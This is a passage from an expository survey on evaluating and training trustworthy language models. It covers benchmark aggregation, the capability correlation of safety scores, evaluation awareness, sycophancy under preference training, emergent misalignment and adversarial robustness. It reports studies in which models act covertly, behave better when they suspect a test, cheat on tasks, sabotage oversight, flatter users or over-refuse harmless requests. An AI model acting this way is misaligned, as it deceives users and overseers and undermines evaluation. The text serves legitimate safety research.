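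Some models were also excessively cautious with harmless requests, which Huang and colleagues call exaggerated safety. Their tutorial, *Science of Trustworthy Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, 2025), gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to "kill a Windows process", which only means stopping a program. They subtract points for this in the safety score, which also includes tests of jailbreaks and toxicity. A model that refused everything would get full marks for jailbreaks and probably for toxicity, but zero for exaggerated safety. With equal weights, it would score about 67 for safety, lower than any language model in the tables, all of which scored at least 82.

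### The averaging rule picks the winner

Imagine two models with these invented scores:

| | Safety | Robustness | Truthfulness | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Model B | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

The same scores rank model A above model B if the benchmark reports the mean, but below it if the benchmark reports the minimum. The mean lets a strength in one property make up for a weakness in another, while the minimum fits NIST's remark about the weakest characteristic.

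Weights offer a middle way. If truthfulness has weight $w$ and the other two properties share the rest, model A scores $90 - 30w$ and beats model B only when $w$ is below 0.4. A hospital that wants accurate advice above all could reasonably give truthfulness half the weight and buy model B, while a company that wants a chatbot for writing fantasy stories could just as reasonably give it less weight and buy model A.

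The same reversal occurs in TrustGen's actual results. CogView-3-Plus, an open image generator from Zhipu AI, had the highest mean score, 75.0 compared with 72.5 for DALL-E 3. Huang and colleagues cite this as evidence that open models can surpass leading proprietary ones. When the models are ranked by their minimum scores, DALL-E 3 comes first with 44.8 and CogView-3-Plus comes fourth with 32.1. DALL-E 3 also scored much higher on safety, 94 to 71. CogView-3-Plus had the higher mean mainly because it scored much better on privacy and fairness.

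Equal averaging at each level can also give individual tests unequal weights in the overall score. TrustGen averages tasks into sub-dimensions, sub-dimensions into dimensions, and dimensions into the overall score. For language models, robustness and safety each make up a seventh of the total. Robustness has no sub-dimensions, but jailbreaks are one of three parts of safety, so they make up a twenty-first. Resistance to noise in the text therefore counts three times as much as resistance to people trying to extract something dangerous. This weighting follows from how Huang and colleagues defined the categories, and they may not have intended it.

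Rankings this close mean little. First and fifth place among the language models are 0.7 points apart, and a five-point error in the suspicious privacy column would move a model's average that far. Chance could also produce a gap of this size. If each of the seven dimensions used 300 independent questions and the models got about 82% right, the standard error of the difference between two overall averages would be about 1.2 points.

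Benchmark developers rarely do this kind of calculation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), that review found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever test items were easy to get.

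### Do safety scores mostly measure ability?

A score has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. The most direct challenge to the validity of safety benchmarks is *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation. They suspected that developers could raise many safety scores just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the gain as progress on safety.

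They began by giving each model a score for general ability. They collected results on 12 ability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge, and put them in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After scaling every column to mean 0 and variance 1, they computed the first principal component, $PC_1$, the set of weights that spreads the models as far apart as possible. The ability of model $i$ is then its weighted total:

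$$c_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues studied. They adjusted every safety score so that higher meant safer, ranked the models by $c_i$ and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation). A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, so the most capable model is also the safest, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

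For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Several safety benchmarks correlated with ability about as strongly as these scores do with each other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral wrongs | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Robustness to sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
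| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment, as answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

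Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked ability closely, but a benchmark's label was a poor guide to whether it did. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both count as tests of robustness, yet only ANLI scores rose with ability. Jailbreak resistance had a correlation of about −30% with ability, which could easily arise by chance with only 26 models, so it is safest to conclude that the two had no clear relation.

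Two versions of BBQ, a test of bias, had equally different results. The ambiguous version, which might ask which of two people was the criminal when the text doesn't say, had a correlation of −37.3%. In the other version, the text contains the answer, so the model mostly has to read carefully, and the correlation was 76.8%. BBQ includes this easier version only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has cited results on it as evidence of safety.

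Calibration shows how ability gets into a score. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. A common measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. Let $c$ now stand for the confidence a model states, and $p(c)$ for how often it is right at that confidence. Ren and colleagues split the Brier score into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(p(c)-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_c\big[p(c)(1-p(c))\big]$$

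The left-hand term is the calibration error. The right-hand term gets smaller as a model becomes more accurate, whatever its calibration. For example, a model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always states 95% and is right 95% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. Calibration error is therefore the better measure of whether models report their uncertainty accurately.

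Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with model ability, and that they concentrate on problems that making models bigger won't solve. The team presented its results in a post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, where readers objected to the method. One pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that developers may have put more safety work into them. The correlation would then reflect the history of AI development and reveal little about the benchmark. It could also change as soon as developers adopted a new safety technique, and a researcher could lower it by choosing which models to include.

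One team member largely accepted this, agreeing that the correlations don't establish a causal connection and may not hold for later models. They thought the method made most sense for comparing models trained in the same way, but still saw the correlations as a practical starting point for guessing which safety problems will persist. According to the post, TruthfulQA seemed less related to ability among weaker models.

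The result also matters more to a research funder than to a hospital choosing a chatbot. If a more capable chatbot gives patients fewer false answers, the hospital has good reason to prefer it and need not care that the truthfulness benchmark mostly measures ability. But the funder would be wasting money on truthfulness research if developers were going to produce the same improvement anyway by training larger models.

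A low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Scoring models by coin toss would also give a correlation near zero. Researchers therefore need to check both that scores on tests of the same property correlate (convergent validity) and that scores on tests of different properties don't correlate too strongly (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks.

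Safety benchmarks for AI agents may disagree about which models are safer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) mentions an earlier comparison in which 12 models took four such benchmarks and the results agreed little. The paper extends that comparison to more models and adjusts for general ability. It also examines whether a model that is good at spotting unsafe behaviour in records of other agents is likely to act safely itself.

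One of the tests it audits, R-Judge, has models label such records and scores the models by F1, which combines the share of their "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records they catch. If half the records were unsafe, a model that labelled every record unsafe would get an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.7 would be only slightly better.

HELM Safety, a widely used suite, averages five benchmarks into one number, and even a single benchmark may measure several distinct safety properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to examine whether models have any general tendency to refuse such requests. A model might refuse nearly all questions about weapons and answer nearly all those about fraud. Its overall refusal rate would then depend mostly on how many questions of each kind were in the test.

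Most safety tests are also unlike the situations that people worry about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 68% relied on a single prompt and a single answer. Such a test would have missed the stronger framing effect that Yun and colleagues found in longer medical conversations. Only 38% of the 210 tests explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

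### Leaked tests and recognised tests

A public test loses value when its questions and answers get into the training data, or when it becomes saturated, meaning that so many models get nearly everything right that their scores no longer separate them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks, cites research showing that these two problems have made many public benchmarks invalid. TrustGen's new questions help with leaks but don't prevent saturation. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash all scored 99.36 for robustness. Newer models often contradicted themselves in the medical study by Yun and colleagues, so a near-perfect robustness score probably means that the test is easy.

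Fresh questions don't help if a model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test item as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Many test questions are easy to spot because real users rarely ask a chatbot such things as whether spitting in public is good behaviour.

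A test score can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, report evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from the user, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be taking a test. The model took fewer covert actions when the researchers increased its awareness of being tested, and more when they reduced it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, though the experiment can't show how much.

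Detecting a test doesn't easily help a model answer a hard medical question correctly, so a high accuracy score is still good evidence of ability. But a model that detects a test can behave well until it ends, so scores for sycophancy, deception or obedience to an operator's controls are the most easily distorted. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that greater ability won't automatically improve these properties.

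For a hospital manager, then, an overall score of 82 is fairly weak evidence. The score combines pass rates on unrelated tasks, so it doesn't mean that 82% of the chatbot's answers deserve trust. Huang and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't make a model trustworthy in every context. They also left out the most resource-intensive attacks and those that require access to a model's internal workings, except where such an attack carries over from another model. A high jailbreak score therefore mostly means that the model resisted attacks that need few resources.

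The manager can learn more from the separate scores. If two chatbots took the same version of the test and one is 20 points ahead on privacy, it probably handles the kinds of privacy question in that test better. Whether it also does better with the hospital's patients depends on how similar their questions are to the test's. The models in the 2025 tables all date from 2024 or earlier, so a hospital choosing a chatbot in late 2026 would have to test current models itself. It could use the toolkit Huang and colleagues have published and add questions from its own records.

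## What preference training does to the other properties

Separate scores are also useful because training a model to improve one property can change the others. Preference training is the best-studied example. It can do harm because people sometimes prefer an answer that is false or biased, or that reveals something it shouldn't.

### Reward, and distance from the starting model

Developers first collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From these they usually fit a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. A common assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers to people's choices:

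$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If one answer's reward is higher by 1, people should prefer it 73% of the time.

The developers then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

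Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the model in training. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. $\beta$ is the penalty for each unit of divergence. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate, and preserves some variety in the answers.

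The ideal solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$.

If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, their weights at $\beta=1$ are $e\approx 2.718$ and 1. The preferred answer's probability therefore rises from 50% to $2.718/3.718$, or 73%, which is about how often people chose it. At $\beta=0.1$, the weights are $e^{10}\approx 22{,}026$ and 1, so the model gives the preferred answer over 99.9% of the time, even though people preferred it only 73% of the time.

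Now let the preferred answer be pleasing but false. A man with chest pain asks whether it could just be indigestion, and raters tend to like "almost certainly" better than "you need to see a doctor today". The formula has no term for truth, so truth can affect the result only through the rewards and the starting probabilities. A truthful starting model gives good protection when $\beta$ is high and very little when it is low:

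| False answer's starting probability | After training, $\beta=1$ | After training, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |

Real training only approximates this solution, so the figures aren't predictions. But they show how a modest preference for reassurance could outweigh a model's initial tendency to be truthful nearly all the time.

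Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They rearranged the ideal solution to express the reward through the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to a response. DPO has the same ideal solution as training with a reward model, so a pleasing falsehood has the same advantage.

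### Five properties before and after

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured such side effects in four small open models: Pythia at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They trained the models on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants.

They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with DPO and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that uses a separate reward model. The reward model agreed with people on 69% of comparisons it hadn't seen. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO. They tested the models before training, after SFT, and after PPO or DPO.

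| Property | Test | Average change | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of each of about 1,200 provocative sentence openings | Negligible | SFT raised it slightly; PPO and DPO lowered it again |
| Stereotypical bias | Share of 1,152 biased statements that the model agreed with | Up 150% | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Share of 983 wrong actions that the model failed to call wrong | Down 31%, an improvement | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
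| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA | Down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Leaks of a personal detail that the user had asked the model to keep private | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |

The bias score rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8. The share of wrong actions that the models missed fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO.

Li and colleagues explain the toxicity result with the data, in which an automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. Imitating the preferred answers therefore taught the models some toxicity, while comparing the pairs taught them to avoid it. For privacy, Li and colleagues suggest that comparisons about helpfulness made the models more likely to obey the user's latest request, even after the same user had asked for secrecy. For bias, they suggest that the models had learned to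 agree with users.

This last explanation may also apply to machine ethics. Both tests made the model choose between yes and no. In the bias test, "yes" meant agreeing with a stereotype. In the ethics test, every action was wrong, so "yes, this is morally wrong" was always the right answer. A model that became more likely to say yes would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. Including some innocent actions in the ethics test would have exposed this. Without them, the improvement in machine ethics, the only clear one, may be partly an artefact.

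SFT caused most of the change in bias and truthfulness, although people who blame RLHF for such problems usually mean the reinforcement learning step. Replacing PPO with a better algorithm while keeping the same data would probably have fixed little.

To trace the changes to particular training examples, Li and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how the loss (a measure of error) on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ counted for slightly more:

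$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=-\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ describes how the loss on one example responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and $H$ describes how the overall training loss curves. Roughly, if the same parameter changes would reduce the loss on both examples, giving $z$ more weight helps with $z'$. But $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can compute its inverse for a model with billions of them. The team compressed the changes that training had made to each layer, then used an approximation called DataInf.

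For each stage of training, they used that stage's loss and test examples that paired a model's answers from before and after the stage. For PPO they had to use the reward model's loss, so those estimates describe the language model only indirectly. They averaged the results into a contribution score between −1 and 1 for each stage and property. A high score meant that many training examples had pushed the property in the direction it moved, while a low score usually meant that a few examples accounted for most of the change.

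Li and colleagues also picked out examples that looked harmful to a human reader, and the estimates mostly matched that judgement. Developers could use such estimates to remove damaging examples before training, but the researchers did not test whether removing them and training again makes the damage disappear.

The models in the study date from 2023 and are tiny by current standards. The researchers expected larger models to follow the same trends, but their only evidence was earlier work in which size alone didn't make models more trustworthy. They attributed the rise in bias to the models' tendency to agree with users, an explanation that later research has tested much more closely.

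### Sycophancy, or approval without truth

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let $p$ be the starting model's chance of agreeing, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the agreeing and the correcting answers. In the ideal solution, the chance of agreeing changes by

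$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If $\beta$ is high, this roughly means that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If $\beta$ is low, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers have the higher average.

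Shapira and colleagues then tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the rewards had favoured agreement and fell on the others. Optimising for approval can therefore also make a model more truthful, and in these tests it tended to do so on most prompts.

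Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If so, a hospital that trained its chatbot on patients' ratings of replies to their own questions would be using data especially prone to this bias.

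Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;\beta\log(m_1/m_0)\big)$$

In the chest-pain example, the penalty is exactly 1, which cancels the reward gap. To use it, developers would need to know which beliefs are false and have a program that reliably detects when the model agrees with them. The model might learn to exploit that program's mistakes. The team proved that their correction changes the rest of training as little as possible, but didn't test it in a full training run. The penalty also doesn't reduce sycophancy the model had before preference training.

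*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five open families, from the end of pretraining to release, and found two forms of sycophancy with different origins. The pretrained models already deferred to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". The habit of backing down when a user objected to an answer was rare in those models and appeared in later training.

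Yao and colleagues tested prompts that claim a wrong answer is correct. They measured the correct answer's lead over the wrong one in log-probability, and how much of that lead the claim removed. The model switches to the wrong answer only if the claim removes the whole lead. A professor's claim already moved every pretrained model more than an unreliable stranger's claim did. Later training preserved this kind of ranking in 196 of 200 comparisons, but made the models' leads two to twenty times larger.

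The finished models therefore changed their answers less often than the pretrained ones, although suggestions influenced them at least as strongly. A robustness test that only counts changed answers would count this as an improvement. But an answer's larger lead over the alternatives makes it harder to correct when it is wrong, as well as harder to change with a bad suggestion when it is right.

The researchers tested objections by letting the model answer and then replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The released models abandoned over half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6 and 52% of those they held most firmly. Naming a wrong alternative changed more answers. When "I think the answer is X" appeared in the prompt, the later versions changed their answers on 12 to 52% of the questions they had got right, compared with 61 to 100% when it came as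 a reply. Several models gave up their firmest answers almost as readily as their weakest, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration.

Preference training is not the only cause of this weakness. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT version gave way to pressure most and DPO reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 every stage made it worse. SFT also increased agreement with stereotypes more than any other stage in the models Li and colleagues tested. The main experiments of Yao and colleagues used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the rates for the best current models could be quite different. But the weakness persists in newer commercial models, which changed their medical conclusions under pressure from a patient in the study by Yun and colleagues.

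### Emergent misalignment

Preference data cover many subjects, so it isn't very surprising that training on them has wide effects. In emergent misalignment, even training on one narrow subject changes the model's behavior on others.

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as material for a security course. The code was nearly identical in the two cases, so the models must have been responding to the intent it implied.

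*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that emergent misalignment isn't specific to programming. The researchers had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to notice in a dataset.

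Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a complete bad answer. From this, Wang and colleagues inferred that the model probably already had some representation of malicious conduct, which the training only had to activate.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and strengthened each one to see how the model's answers changed. Strengthening the most influential, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

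Other teams have found similar features in open models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four such models and traced the features to web texts about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of internal directions in Qwen2.5-14B that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not undergone this fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

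*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing alignment. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, which erosion of safety training can't explain.

If the persona account is right, properties that benchmarks measure separately partly depend on the same internal features. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives an example. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty as it answered, without retraining it. One version of the technique raised the honesty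 score to 79.4% and reduced misaligned answers to 24.2%, while another produced 74.6% and 20.8%. Steering towards honesty therefore removed 40 to 50% of the other misalignment, so the two properties are connected but not identical.

It is less certain how easily narrow training activates such a persona. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. The apparent recovery of misaligned models after a handful of good examples was mostly an artefact of response length. Wang and colleagues had reported full recovery after 200 harmless examples, a result that now needs checking with responses of matched length.

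The size of the effect also depends on the measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that a single rate can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage varied between questions and was partly predictable from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B was rare but broad in content.

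More realistic training data have had milder effects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks didn't become broadly malicious, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This narrower result may matter more in practice, because a developer is more likely to accidentally reward cheating than to train on thousands of deliberately bad answers.

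### Methods that help with more than one property

Links between properties can also work in a developer's favour. Sycophancy and many jailbreaks have a common structure, in which a model that would respond well to a plain request responds badly when the prompt contains something irrelevant, such as the user's opinion or a fictional frame. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treated both as failures of consistency. The simpler version of their method has three steps:

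1. Give the model a plain prompt and record its answer.
2. Add the irrelevant material to the prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer to the altered prompt.

The other version trains the model's internal activity, instead of its words, to match across the two prompts. Both versions reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Gemma models without lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The simpler version slightly raised accuracy for two of the larger models.

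On one set of harmful requests, the simpler version cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also increased over-refusal, which Huang and colleagues call exaggerated safety. Averaged over two jailbreak test sets and two sets of harmless requests, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time with the simpler version and the model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 38.1% and 88.3% for the internal version. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would fix the over-refusal, but they didn't add any in these experiments.

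This method doesn't ask raters to choose between a pleasing answer and a true one, so it avoids that source of sycophancy. But it works only if the model already answers the plain prompt well. Irpan and colleagues kept only the jailbreak data where the model had refused the plain request, and they warn that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Applying it to the imaginary chatbot that tells everyone with chest pain not to worry would make the bad advice harder to correct. The researchers also trained against sycophancy and jailbreaks in separate runs, so their results don't show whether one run could fix both.

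In the moral-judgement experiments of Li, Teng and colleagues, a single training run improved both judgement and robustness. But a developer who chose their method over standard alignment training would get a smaller improvement in judgement in exchange for the gain in robustness.

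## Why good behaviour fails under changed conditions, and what robustness costs

A model that has learned the right behaviour may not keep it when the input changes. Researchers worked out most of the theory of this problem on image classifiers, which can switch from a right answer to a wrong one after a change too small for a person to see. A well-understood method can protect classifiers, but it usually makes them less accurate. Chatbots are harder to protect because nobody can list the changes they have to withstand.

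### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed reducing the average of the worst losses that an adversary could cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

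Here $x$ is an image drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its correct label, $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change $\delta$ that the adversary may make. For small photographs, researchers often allow any change that shifts each pixel's brightness by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Robust training, which many papers call adversarial training, alternates between the two halves of the formula. A search finds a change to the image that greatly increases the current model's loss, and the developers then adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image. If the final loss were close to zero, almost no change in $\mathcal{S}$ could fool the model. But the guarantee would not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, such as rotating the image.

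Nobody can search $\mathcal{S}$ completely, so Mądry and colleagues used an approximate search. To check whether it missed much, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended in different places but with very similar losses, which suggests that much worse changes, if any exist, are hard to find by this kind of search. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify unaltered images. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, classified 46% of images correctly against the strongest attacks in their tests.

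### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Robust training takes more computing time than standard training and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial example to explain why accuracy falls.

Suppose a classifier has to choose between "pneumonia" ($y=+1$) and "no pneumonia" ($y=-1$), and its input consists of two kinds of feature:

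- One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. In an X-ray, this might be a clearly visible shadow.
- Each of $d$ weak features is a random number with variance 1 and a mean of $3/\sqrt{d}$ in the direction of the label. These might be faint textures.

With 10,000 weak features, each has a mean of only 0.03, and guessing from a single one would be right about 51% of the time. Their average is far more informative. It has the same mean, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The average therefore gives the right label with probability

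$$\Pr\big[\mathcal{N}(3/\sqrt{d},\,1/d)>0\big]=\Phi(3)\approx 99.87\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. A classifier that aims only for accuracy will rely on the weak features.

Now let an adversary shift every feature by up to twice the weak features' mean, which is 0.06. This is tiny compared with the random variation in each weak feature. But it moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier's accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.13%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone stays at 95%. (This holds as long as $6/\sqrt{d}$ is below 1, which requires more than 36 weak features.)

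A cleverer way of combining the features can't avoid the problem. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time can fail in at most a fifth of those. In the other four-fifths, it has to follow the weak features instead of the strong one. The adversary can create the same disagreement whenever the strong feature is right, and the classifier will then be wrong at least four times out of five. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most $0.95\times 0.2$, or 19%. More generally, Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this example, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of $\delta$ is right under attack at most $19\delta$ of the time. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the data distribution itself.

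People seem to be a counterexample to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since they recognise images accurately and tiny changes don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile cues that people ignore. They also found that the effect of robust training on accuracy depends on the amount of data. It made classifiers of handwritten digits more accurate on ordinary images when there were few training examples, but less accurate with the full dataset.

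### How much accuracy it costs

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share it gets right but so close to its decision boundary that an allowed change would flip the answer. The robust error is the sum of the two. If a model misreads 10 of 100 X-rays and an adversary could flip its answer on 30 of the others, its robust error is 40%. A model that labelled every X-ray "pneumonia" would have no boundary error but a large natural error.

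Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(X),Y\big)+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'}L\big(f(X),f(X')\big)\Big]$$

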